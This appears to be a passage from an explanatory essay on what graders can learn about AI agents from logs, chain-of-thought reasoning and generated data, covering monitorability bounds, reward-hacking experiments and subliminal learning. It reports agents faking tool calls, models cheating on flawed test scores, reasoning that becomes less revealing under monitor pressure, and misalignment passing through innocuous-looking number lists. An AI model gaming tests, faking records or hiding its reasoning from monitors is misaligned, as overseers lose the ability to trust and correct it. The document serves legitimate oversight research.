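The contents of a report can reveal much more. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time if all the lines needed to identify it had appeared in their tool results, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. If an agent was equally likely to have seen those lines or not, a grader with a list of the planted defects but no log could judge which was true by checking whether the agent reported the defect, and would be right (1 + 0.832 − 0.018)/2, or 90.7%, of the time.

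This clue would be much less useful for Shin's question. An agent that reads 50 files in one batch can find the same defects as an agent that opens them one at a time, so its report may be just as good.

### Passing on the log

If D is a fact about which tools an agent used, a complete log L leaves no uncertainty about D, so I(D;T,L) = H(D), the highest value possible. A grader given only the text T can learn at most I(D;T), which can be anywhere from zero to H(D). The evaluator therefore sets the limit on what a grader can learn about D by choosing which record to pass on, before choosing a grader.

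To distinguish what an agent did from what it says it did, a grader needs a log that the agent cannot alter. Smyth and colleagues cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about agents that expected a scorer to inspect their records. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

In Mohammadi's test, catching faults that left the reply unchanged depended entirely on the log. When Qwen 2.5 14B saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. The instructions mattered too. In a later run, the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, and its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate was 0.69 instead of 1.

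A judge with access to the log can still miss failures that the log would reveal. Some of Mohammadi's faulty runs ended with an invented promise or claim, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription when the log showed no cancellation. The step-checking judge caught one of these four sentences all eight times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes judges that treated long, complex sequences of tool calls as evidence of success, whether or not any call had changed the data it was supposed to change.

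A program can replace the judge for some procedures. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) write rules such as "search before answering" in a formal logic and compute a compliance score directly from the log. To show why this is needed, they describe two runs that give the same answer to a question about some code. In one, the agent searched and read the files first, and in the other it looked nothing up.

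How an agent completes a task can matter even to an evaluator who only wants to measure ability. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that an agent that fixes a bug may have understood it or may have copied the fix from the project's history, but the pass mark is the same either way.

### A better record or a better judge

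*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026), whose authors all work at the company Hosho, compares the value of a better record with that of a better judge. On seven public benchmarks, they varied whether a judge saw the material that an output was supposed to respect, such as a source document. When a system looks up passages before answering, its tool log includes those passages.

In two tests, access to the source documents mattered more than the choice of judge, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. In the first, three judges assessed 1,100 claims. Their balanced accuracies were between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Balanced accuracy averages the share of bad claims caught and the share of good claims passed, so chance is 0.5. The second test used answers in which people had marked the errors. It measured F1, which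 combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were correct. The most capable judge scored 0.217 without the sources, and a mid-tier judge scored 0.336 with them.

Without sources, the three judges had similarly low scores. The researchers acknowledge that this plateau doesn't establish a ceiling, because a better reader might still find more in the same text. The benefit of having the source also varied. On one set of dialogues, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639.

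Extra material can also make a judge worse. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for false sentences in news summaries, with or without the original article and a correct summary written by a person.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| Correct summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 31% |
| Article and correct summary | 0.618 | 70% |

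This judge apparently flagged true sentences because the correct summary happened to leave them out. Extra information can't make an ideal grader worse, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. A reference answer helped a great deal on questions with a single right answer, as the answer keys did in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

Feedback from a badly informed judge can make a model's answers worse. In one experiment, models revised their answers using feedback from a judge that could not see the instructions the models had to follow. The share of requirements they met fell from 84% to 70%, whereas simply telling them to revise raised it to 87%.

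The researchers set numerical thresholds for their predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met them. Their records of these predictions were private, so outsiders can't check them. The measured differences are therefore more convincing than the theory of regulation the researchers use to explain them.

A judge may need only part of the record to check an agent's claims. When the judge saw only the 11% of the source closest to the claims it was checking, it kept 98% of its ability to find errors, with slightly more false alarms. Selecting excerpts this way works for finding errors in what an agent wrote, but a grader looking for skipped steps needs the complete list of tool calls, because a skipped step leaves no log entry to select.

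## Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating

Most leading language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, can reveal a plan to cheat before the model carries it out, and developers use other models to read it for signs of misbehaviour. When such a grader misses something, either the reasoning lacked the information or the grader failed to extract it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, separate these two kinds of failure. Their framework has four variables:

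- X is the prompt.
- Z is the written reasoning.
- O is the final output.
- Y is the attribute the grader is looking for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

The prompt X influences the reasoning Z, and together they produce the output. Y replaces D and depends only on the prompt and the output. As in Shin's study, it is a fact about a single run. The transcript T consists of X and Z, so the grader sees neither the output nor any tool calls.

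An ideal grader that could see the prompt and output would not need the reasoning, because those two already contain all the information about whether the output cheats. For real graders, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than reading only actions and outputs. Anwar and colleagues explain this in terms of usable information. The reasoning may state plainly what a limited grader would struggle to work out from a finished program.

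### How much the reasoning can add

A grader may be able to guess Y from the prompt alone, for example if a model cheats mostly on hard problems. Let δ be the increase in an ideal grader's accuracy when it reads the reasoning as well as the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X)).

Here I(Y;Z|X) is the information, measured in nats, that the reasoning gives about Y to someone who already has the prompt. One nat is about 1.44 bits. If the reasoning gives 0.02 nats, δ is at most √0.04, or 20 percentage points.

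The proof starts with how much reading the reasoning changes the grader's probability for each possible value of Y. Accuracy can't rise by more than the sum of the absolute changes. By Pinsker's inequality, this sum is at most the square root of twice the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The average KL divergence is I(Y;Z|X), and the average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, so the average gain in accuracy is at most √(2I(Y;Z|X)).

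The limit can be halved. Accuracy depends on the probability of a single value of Y, which can't change by more than the total variation distance, and that distance is half the sum used in the proof. So δ is at most √(I(Y;Z|X)/2), and 0.02 nats allows a gain of at most 10 points. If Y is a yes-or-no attribute with even odds, raising accuracy from 50% to 60% takes almost exactly 0.02 nats, so the limit can't be tightened much further.

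Anwar and colleagues also work out the minimum information needed to reach a given accuracy. For the same yes-or-no attribute, 70% accuracy requires at least 0.119 bits, 90% requires 0.531 and 99% requires 0.919. Going from 90% to 99% takes nearly as much additional information as going from 70% to 90%. Having the minimum information doesn't guarantee the corresponding accuracy. For example, the 0.108 bits in the telltale-sign example allowed only 60% accuracy.

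### Reasoning that matters but doesn't reveal the attribute

Some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. Emmons and colleagues, whom Anwar and colleagues cite, argued from experiments that graders can monitor reasoning well in such cases. The framework supports only part of this argument. If the model needs its reasoning, the reasoning must carry some information about the output, so I(O;Z|X) is above zero. The chain rule splits this quantity in two:

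I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X).

The left side is the information the reasoning Z gives about the whole output O. The terms on the right are the information it gives about the attribute Y and the information it gives about everything else in the output. If the left side is zero, the reasoning can't help a grader find Y. This follows from the data processing inequality for the chain Z → O → Y with the prompt held fixed.

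A model's reasoning can provide information about its output without helping a grader detect cheating. Suppose a model decides in its reasoning whether its program will sort a list in ascending or descending order, with each equally likely, and the program always follows this plan. Whether the program also cheats is random and independent of the reasoning. The reasoning then provides one bit of information about the output and none about cheating.

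The information about an attribute Y that is missing from the reasoning is I(Y;O|X,Z), which is how much the output O would still reveal about Y to someone who had read the prompt X and the reasoning Z. Anwar and colleagues expect it to be small for attributes that depend on the overall plan and large for those that depend on details. For example, a model may describe a correct algorithm and then write a program that runs out of memory because of a choice it never mentioned.

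In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in experiments with four Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 models. They looked at correct answers that a model gave less than 1% of the time without reasoning, and measured how often a detail in the prompt had influenced them. For example, if a model diagnosed a patient correctly 50% of the time when the prompt gave the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it didn't, they would conclude that sex had influenced at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses.

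On a difficult medical task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of such answers, and one clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a model may need to write out its reasoning for one part of a problem, such as converting units, but take account of the patient's age without writing anything about it. They expect graders to do better when the model needs many consecutive steps to process the property itself.

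This experiment tested only whether the reasoning displayed the influence, so the text may still have encoded it in a less obvious way. The experiment also falls outside Anwar and colleagues' framework, because the output doesn't determine what influenced it. A model's awareness of being tested also falls outside the framework if the model never writes it down.

### Two errors of a real grader

Even if the reasoning contains enough information, a grader may fail to use it. In the framework, an ideal grader uses the model's true probabilities, π(O|X,Z), to predict which outputs will follow from the reasoning, then judges each output by the correct standard, g(Y|X,O). A real grader has only approximations of these, q(O|X,Z) and v(Y|X,O).

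The information gap is the average KL divergence between π and q. Despite its name, it measures how badly the grader predicts what this model will do after writing this reasoning, not how much information the text lacks. A grader might not know, for instance, that "the usual fix" in one model's reasoning means a particular piece of code.

The elicitation error is the average KL divergence between g and v. It measures how badly the grader would judge the attribute even if it knew the output. For example, a grader could predict a program exactly and still misjudge whether it cheats, perhaps because the grader's instructions define cheating vaguely.

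Anwar and colleagues prove that

accuracy lost ≤ √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error)).

Their proof uses a version of the data processing inequality for KL divergence. They compare the ideal grader's and the real grader's joint probabilities for the output and the attribute, then discard the output, which can't increase the divergence.

If both errors are small, the grader must be nearly as accurate as the ideal one. But a grader can be that accurate even if the errors are not both small, because the information gap includes mistakes unrelated to the attribute. For example, a grader that expects the wrong variable names has a larger information gap even if it judges every program correctly.

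Training the grader on examples of the model's prompts, reasoning and outputs can reduce the information gap, while more computing power or clearer instructions can reduce the elicitation error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation by Algaba and colleagues in which the benefit of seeing a model's reasoning depended substantially on the grader's strength and on whether it could see the prompt.

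Anwar and colleagues expect the elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, because these models are poor at hiding one line of reasoning inside another. They note that in many known failures, the grader misjudged the reasoning for reasons other than hidden reasoning.

Evidence from the newest models supports part of this view. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports no evidence of hidden encoding in the model's reasoning. But it reports that the reasoning is less likely to include incriminating information than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A better grader can't recover information that is missing from the text. The evidence that Astra can evade graders comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to try.

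*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes reports from Anthropic and Google DeepMind that their latest models have also become harder to monitor. It quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra can complete a "greatly expanded" set of tasks without any written reasoning. Any reasoning Astra does write for those tasks need not be informative about its output.

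Davies and Bearman recommend that developers disclose how much access to the reasoning improves a grader that already sees the model's actions. The measure δ instead compares against a grader that has only the prompt. If the actions fully determine the attribute, an ideal grader that sees them would gain nothing from the reasoning, so any improvement in a real grader shows that the reasoning makes information already in the actions easier to use.

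### A copy of the model as its own grader

A grader has no information gap if the probabilities it assigns to outputs, q, are the same as the model's own, π. An evaluator can achieve this by giving a copy of the model the prompt and the reasoning, having it write several outputs, and judging those. The evaluator can still misjudge these outputs, so the elicitation error remains. Asking the copy whether the reasoning shows cheating doesn't guarantee that the information gap disappears, because its answer may not match the outputs it would have written.

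A copy of the model provides information about how that particular model gets from reasoning to output. Suppose a model cheats half the time and always includes the word "blue" in its reasoning when it is about to cheat and "green" when it isn't. An outside grader that considers the opposite convention equally likely learns nothing about cheating from either word. The copy's outputs follow the same convention as the model's, so a grader that uses them gets one full bit of information about whether the model is cheating.

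The data processing inequality still holds. If the model is known and fixed, the text carries one bit of information about whether the model cheated, and the copy only comes closer to the theorem's ideal grader, which knows the model's conventions. If the evaluator doesn't know which convention the model uses, the text alone carries none, and the copy's weights count as outside knowledge, K, like the second coin toss in the earlier example.

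Anwar and colleagues say this explains Stickland and Korbak's earlier finding that the best monitor for a model trained to encode its reasoning was the model itself. Sharing only the starting weights of the model that wrote the text can also matter, even when the text is just a list of numbers.

### Training that changes what the reasoning reveals

Anwar and colleagues tested their ideas by training small models on tasks with deliberate loopholes in the scoring. The coding problems came from MBPP, a set of 974 short Python tasks. The model was given two tests and earned a reward if its program passed both. A program counted as cheating if it passed both but failed a third, hidden test. The mathematics problems came from BigMath, and the scoring accepted either the correct answer or any negative number.

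Both experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the model. The grader, a separate copy that received no further training, read the prompt and reasoning and decided whether the model was cheating. The researchers made cheating more likely by first training the coding model on examples of it and by hinting in the mathematics prompt that negative answers earned more. The cheating rates therefore aren't estimates of how often models cheat in ordinary use.

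They compared several rewards. One used only the flawed score, and another added a bonus when the grader judged the reasoning honest. A third also rewarded reasoning that was informative about the output. For comparison, they trained some models on a true score without the loophole.

To measure informativeness, the researchers had the model write 16 pairs of reasoning and output for each prompt. They compared the probability of each output given its own reasoning with its average probability given all 16 pieces of reasoning:

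Î = log π(o|z,x) − log[(1/16) Σ π(o|zₖ,x)].

The result is high when an output follows from its own reasoning much more than from the others. Its average is a lower bound on I(O;Z|X), and computing it doesn't require anyone to label outputs as cheating. The researchers divided it by the output's length, so their estimates can't be used directly in the square-root bound.

| Task and reward | Outputs that cheat | Grader's accuracy | Best fixed verdict | Correct outputs |
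|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, flawed score | 95.7% | 92.5% | 95.7% | 3.3% |
| Coding, plus grader's approval | 72.0% | 28.5% | 72.0% | 25.4% |
| Coding, plus approval and informativeness | 11.9% | 88.9% | 88.1% | 71.2% |
| Coding, true score | 7.0% | 92.1% | 93.0% | 78.3% |
| Mathematics, flawed score | 99.1% | 31.9% | 99.1% | 0.6% |
| Mathematics, plus grader's approval | 96.9% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 1.4% |
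| Mathematics, plus approval and informativeness | 1.3% | 94.3% | 98.7% | 19.0% |
| Mathematics, true score | 2.6% | 90.2% | 97.4% | 23.6% |

These are averages over three training runs. The "best fixed verdict" column, calculated from the cheating rates, shows how often a grader would be right if it gave every transcript the more common verdict. The calculation treats honest failures as honest.

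Rewarding the model for the grader's approval made the grader much less accurate on both tasks. On mathematics, the grader's accuracy was low even when its verdicts played no part in training. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* also found that supervising only a model's outputs can make its reasoning less revealing. So an evaluator can't assume that reasoning stays informative just because nobody trained the model to satisfy a grader that reads it.

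Adding the informativeness reward greatly reduced cheating, but the grader's high accuracy afterwards doesn't by itself show how much the reasoning revealed about the cheating that remained. On mathematics, the accuracy of a grader that called everything honest would have risen from 3.1% to 98.7%, because the model had almost stopped cheating. The real grader ended slightly below that. On coding, it was only 0.8 points more accurate than always giving the same verdict.

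Other measurements give some evidence that the reasoning became more informative. GPT-5.4-mini rated, from 0 to 4, how completely the reasoning explained the final output. Adding the informativeness reward raised the rating from 1.7 to 2.6 on coding, but only from 3.27 to 3.33 on mathematics. In coding runs with a smaller Qwen model and no reward for the grader's approval, informativeness training generally led the grader to miss less cheating but raise more false alarms.

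The informativeness reward was less successful when the researchers trained a coding version of Qwen to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The flawed score rewarded any translation that compiled, even if its meaning was wrong. Adding the informativeness reward to training on the score and the grader's approval reduced cheating from 98.4% to 25.7%. The grader's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 51.2%, but it would have been 74.3% if the grader had called everything honest.

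A model could game this reward by copying its output into its reasoning. Copying increased greatly on the Lean task, where the model often drafted a translation before finishing it. But removing the copied passages changed the grader's accuracy by at most 1.54 percentage points on any of the three tasks, so copying doesn't explain the results.

Models trained with the reward gave fewer correct outputs than models trained on the true score, by 7 percentage points on coding and nearly 5 on mathematics. Fixing the scoring would be better when an evaluator can do it, but often nobody knows where the loopholes are.

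These experiments don't establish whether a grader failed because the text lacked information or because the grader misread it, since the researchers had no ideal grader for comparison. But telling a grader more can make it more accurate. With Llama 3.1 8B as the grader on the mathematics task, 53.1% of honest answers were flagged under the original instructions and 13.4% under new instructions that described the loophole. When the researchers made approval from the grader with the new instructions part of the reward, cheating stayed low in two of three runs, but in the third the model cheated on almost every problem.

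The informativeness reward can't close the information gap, because it measures how well the model's reasoning predicts its output, not how well the grader understands that reasoning. Of five runs with a smaller Qwen model on simple equations, the one with the highest estimated informativeness produced reasoning the grader could not follow. The model also became much worse at solving the equations in that run. Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the reward with the grader's probabilities instead, which would favour reasoning the grader can understand, but they have not tried this.

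## Number lists that carry a trait no reader can find

A text can carry information about the model that wrote it even if the text is about something else. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed this with lists of numbers. They gave a language model, the teacher, a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls, and had it continue sequences such as "285, 574, 384". They discarded every reply that broke a strict format, so only numbers remained. They then trained the original model, without the instruction, on the remaining replies and asked this student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

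Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises results that *Nature* published in April 2026. Student models trained on number lists from a GPT-4.1 teacher named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. The second group also trained on a teacher's number lists, so such training can't by itself explain the gap.

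The data processing inequality, which usually limits what a grader can learn, here shows that the number lists must contain information about the teacher's trait. Let D be the trait, T the lists, which include no reasoning or tool calls, and V the student's answer. The student's only link to the trait was the lists, so I(D;V) ≤ I(D;T). Suppose the teacher is equally likely to love owls or to have no favourite, and the student names owls 60% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. A guess about the teacher based on one student answer is then right (1 + 0.60 − 0.12)/2, or 74%, of the time. The answer carries 0.19 bits about the teacher, so the lists must carry at least 0.19 bits.

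The same method transmits harmful traits as well as a love of owls. Cloud and colleagues trained students on numbers from a misaligned teacher, after removing numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and the students gave harmful answers. They also had a misaligned teacher write out its reasoning, and kept only samples with correct answers and reasoning that looked aligned. Students trained on these samples became misaligned too, while students of aligned teachers did not. So reasoning that looks aligned can still carry information about the disposition of the model that wrote it.

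### What readers of the lists missed

Cloud and colleagues searched the data for the traits. They inspected many examples themselves and saw no sign of the traits. They also prompted language models to act as classifiers and tried in-context learning, in which a model receives the examples in its prompt instead of training on them. Neither method detected the traits reliably.

The failure of in-context learning is the most surprising. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that even a student model with hundreds or thousands of the examples in its prompt could not identify the trait. Training on the lists changes what the model prefers, so the lists do encode the trait, but these graders could not identify it by reading them.

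The base model also mattered. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed the trait to GPT-4.1 nano students but not to Qwen2.5 students. However, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o transmitted traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved version of a partly trained model. Cloud and colleagues concluded that the lists contain patterns specific to one model rather than generally meaningful content.

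### Shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues also prove that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever inputs produced those outputs.

The core of the argument is short. Suppose training has shifted the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, and let J(x) be the matrix that describes how the model's output on input x responds to small changes in its weights. On x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ. If the student reduces the squared difference by gradient descent, its weights move by a positive multiple of the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. To see whether this points the same way as the teacher's shift, take its dot product with Δ:

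Δ · average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ = average of |J(x)Δ|² ≥ 0.

The result is positive unless the teacher's shift changes none of the outputs. If Δ was a training step towards loving owls, the student has also taken a small step in that direction. A student with different starting weights would have a different matrix J, so the result would not necessarily be positive.

This theorem assumes that the student takes one small training step and copies the teacher's exact outputs, but real students take many steps and see only sampled text. It also doesn't apply directly to a teacher that gets its trait from instructions, because that teacher has the same weights as the student and Δ is zero. The theorem helps explain the effect but doesn't predict its size.

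A small experiment shows how little the training data need to have in common with the trait. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a teacher and a student that are small networks with the same starting weights. Each has one set of outputs for classifying handwritten digits and another, "ghost" set with no task. The teacher learns to classify digits, which changes its ghost outputs because both sets depend on the same inner layers. The student then learns only to copy the teacher's ghost outputs on images of random noise. Cloud and colleagues found that the student learned to classify digits without ever seeing a digit, a label or the teacher's classifications.

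The *Nature* version weakens the link to shared weights. According to a summary from the DAIR.AI Academy, it adds replications on Google's Gemma models and digit experiments in which the trait passes between networks with different starting weights. Nature Asia reports that the effect occurs "mainly" when teacher and student are the same model, whereas the 2025 account said it occurred only when they shared a base model.

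Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this more thoroughly in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models that come in versions with different starting weights and training data. They counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, and measured by how much these students exceeded their own matched controls.

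| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

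Every row shows more transfer than chance, so transfer requires neither shared weights nor a shared architecture, though both greatly affect how much occurs. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

Tang and colleagues then tested which feature of the lists carries the trait. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, then replaced all the numbers in an ordinary model's lists with random draws at those frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. The artificial lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. Earlier experiments on larger models had suggested that frequencies alone carry little of the trait. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled a GPT-4.1 nano teacher's numbers across its replies, transfer fell sharply.

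By counting how often each number appears in the Pythia lists and in samples from the unmodified model, a reader could probably tell that something had changed. Working out that the change has to do with elephants is much harder, because nothing in the counts refers to an animal. For that, the reader would need examples from teachers with known traits, or access to the model itself.

Lists can carry a trait even when a student trained on them fails to learn it. Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from different stages of Pythia's training, and found that some checkpoints transmitted a preference well but acquired one poorly. Lists from one such checkpoint had more effect on later versions of the model than on the checkpoint itself.

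### Disputes over the mechanism

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on training the student with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits how complex it can be. With Qwen2.5-7B, a love of cats transferred best at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64. Transfer weakened at higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

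The title is overstated. Tang and colleagues found transfer in a small Pythia model when they trained all its weights. The best learning rate can also vary with rank, which may explain part of the pattern Nief and colleagues found.

They trained one student on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, using a system prompt, or standing instruction, that said the student was ChatGPT. When asked about its favourite animal under the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time. Under Qwen's default prompt, it did so only 0.9% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. Someone who tested the student only under the default prompt would have concluded that it had not learned a preference for wolves.

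Hadley and Gultepe ask whether the link between trait and numbers is meaningful. A cat-loving model might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. Or the link could be an accident of the model's weights. To find out, they added random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. They reasoned that noise should drown out meaningful links but create more accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

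This supports the view that accidental links matter, and it fits the weak transfer between different models. But adding accidental links can strengthen transfer even if meaningful links caused most of it before. Hadley and Gultepe ran only one version of the test, and they acknowledge that it doesn't show what causes the effect in an unaltered model.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues give a third account in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In two open models, they found that the instruction to love an animal had nearly the same effect as adding one such vector, and that the student learned a similar vector during training. Instructions that no single vector approximated well did not transfer to the student.

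Hadley and Gultepe's results partly conflict with this. They trained steering vectors directly on the number lists, which worked very well when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector. It failed when the trait came from an instruction, even though LoRA training on the same lists transferred the trait. Blank and colleagues don't claim to explain every case, and the two groups used different models, so both may be right about the models they tested.

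### A reader that names the animal

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) found a way to identify the trait without training a student, but it requires the model's weights. Human readers and prompted models had failed to identify the trait, which had suggested that this was impossible.

They begin by showing that the lists should, in theory, identify the teacher's instruction. Call the teacher's true instruction s\*, and suppose a reader tests some other instruction s by calculating how improbable it makes the teacher's replies. Averaged over all the replies the teacher might give, the result is

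loss(s) = constant + average KL divergence between the model's replies under s\* and under s.

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions of replies are the same and positive otherwise. The true instruction therefore has the lowest possible loss, and Hu and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no other instruction has a loss that low. With enough data and unlimited time, a reader could find the true instruction by trying every one.

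Nobody can try every possible instruction, so Hu and colleagues built a shortcut called SALVE. It replaces the instruction with 128 vectors, which need not correspond to any words, and adjusts them by gradient descent to make the number lists as probable as possible. It then prompts the model to repeat its instruction in words. The answers are often useless, so SALVE builds up the text one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predict the lists.

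SALVE was tested on number lists from Qwen2.5-7B teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs for each animal. Its text named the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs. One result for the cat lists described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". GPT-5.4-mini, which saw samples of the lists and the scores of its earlier guesses, never named the right animal in 20 runs. One of its guesses described a strict solver of number puzzles. Several methods that used the model's gradients but didn't have it put the result into words found instructions that predicted the lists fairly well but were gibberish.

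Two Llama models changed little after training on lists from Llama teachers, but SALVE still recovered the animal from those lists. When Hu and colleagues changed how they trained the students, for example by adding 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt, the Llama students acquired the preference too. The lists had therefore contained the information, but the original training method had failed to extract it.

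SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector. The method also requires the right weights. It resembles a grader that uses a copy of a model to interpret that model's reasoning, except that the evidence is a list of numbers.

### Usable information

GPT-5.4-mini and SALVE worked from the same number lists, so I(D;T) was the same for both. Describing the difference between them requires a measure that depends on the reader. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) provides one.

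Let F be the set of prediction rules that a reader is able to use. Each rule f takes a transcript and assigns a probability to every possible value of D. Its penalty is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the true value. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a fifty-fifty guess costs one bit. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average penalty of the best rule available:

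H_F(D|T) = minimum over f in F of the average of log₂(1/f(D|T)).

H_F(D) is the lowest average penalty for a reader that doesn't see the transcript. The usable information is the improvement that the transcript makes possible:

I_F(T→D) = H_F(D) − H_F(D|T).

Xu and colleagues require that F let the reader ignore the transcript, so usable information is never negative. If F contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. A smaller F gives no more than that, as long as the reader can state the correct prior odds, because such a reader's penalty is H(D) without the transcript and at least H(D|T) with it.

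Identifying one of four equally likely animals takes two bits of information. If SALVE finds the right animal 90% of the time, whichever animal it is, and names no animal in its failed runs, it extracts 1.8 bits. GPT-5.4-mini's guesses never named the animal, so by the same measure it extracted zero bits.

### Encrypted messages

Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with intercepted messages. Suppose an army will march north or south with equal probability, and a general sends the decision encrypted with RSA. RSA uses a public key, available to anyone, to encrypt messages and a private key to decrypt them. Computing the private key from the public one requires factoring an enormous number, which takes far too long on today's computers. The general also adds a long string of random characters to the message, because otherwise an enemy could encrypt "north" and "south" with the public key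 and see which result matched.

An enemy with unlimited computing power could work out the private key and read the message, so by Shannon's measure the encrypted text and public key carry one full bit about the army's direction. An enemy with ordinary computers can do no better than a fifty-fifty guess. Its uncertainty is one bit with or without the encrypted text, so the usable information is practically zero. Decrypting the message raises the usable information to one bit, while Shannon's measure stays at one bit.

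With a one-time pad, by contrast, the general and the recipient share a secret random key in advance, as long as the message, and use it only once. For a one-bit message, the key can be a coin toss. The general sends the true direction if the coin lands heads and the opposite if it lands tails. An enemy who intercepts "north" and tries both keys gets "north" from one and "south" from the other, with no reason to favour either. More computing power can't help, because the intercepted text is independent of the army's direction. As with the two coin tosses, the text and the key reveal the direction only in combination.

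| What the enemy has | Shannon information | Usable with ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|
| RSA text and public key | 1 bit | About 0 bits |
| Decrypted RSA message | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One-time-pad text | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| One-time-pad text and its key | 1 bit | 1 bit |

For a reader with the model's weights, the number lists are like the RSA message. The reader has enough information to determine the trait, but finding it is hard. SALVE is a partly successful method for doing so.

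For a reader without the weights, the lists look more like the one-time pad, with the weights as the key, except that a model uses the same key for every list it writes. A reader who collected lists from many teachers built on one model, and knew each teacher's trait, could learn which patterns go with which trait. The weak transfer between different models also suggests that their keys are partly alike. So when a grader without the weights finds nothing, it may lack either outside knowledge or skill, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

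### Can computation create information?

Xu and colleagues conclude from cases like decryption that computation can create usable information. They give image recognition as another example. A photograph's pixels contain at least as much information about what it shows as any processed version does, but a simple classifier does much better with features that a neural network has extracted than with the pixels themselves.

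Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, reach a similar conclusion about readers with limited data. Their measure assumes that the reader predicts from the beliefs it has formed so far, instead of using the best rule in a set. Processing the input can improve these predictions. For example, the language model BERT turns a sentence into numbers that contain the same amount of Shannon information about any question as the sentence, but a program with little training data can use the numbers far more easily.

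Their proof uses a counterexample. A random count Y has an average value θ that the reader doesn't know. A coin then lands heads with probability 1/(1 + e^−(Y−θ)), which depends on how far Y is above or below θ. Suppose the reader sees a count of 6 and considers averages of 4 and 8 equally likely. The chance of heads is 88% if the average is 4 and 12% if it is 8, so the reader's best estimate is 50%. If someone subtracts the true average, 4, and gives the reader the result, 2, the reader can estimate 88%, so the processed count is more informative about the coin than the original.

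In a blog post, Nottingham objects that this subtraction assumes the answer to the reader's question, because only someone who knows θ can perform it. He makes the same point about BERT, whose developers trained it on far more text than the sentences it later processes. Nottingham argues more generally that every processing function has to be learned, and that the equations leave out the data it was learned from.

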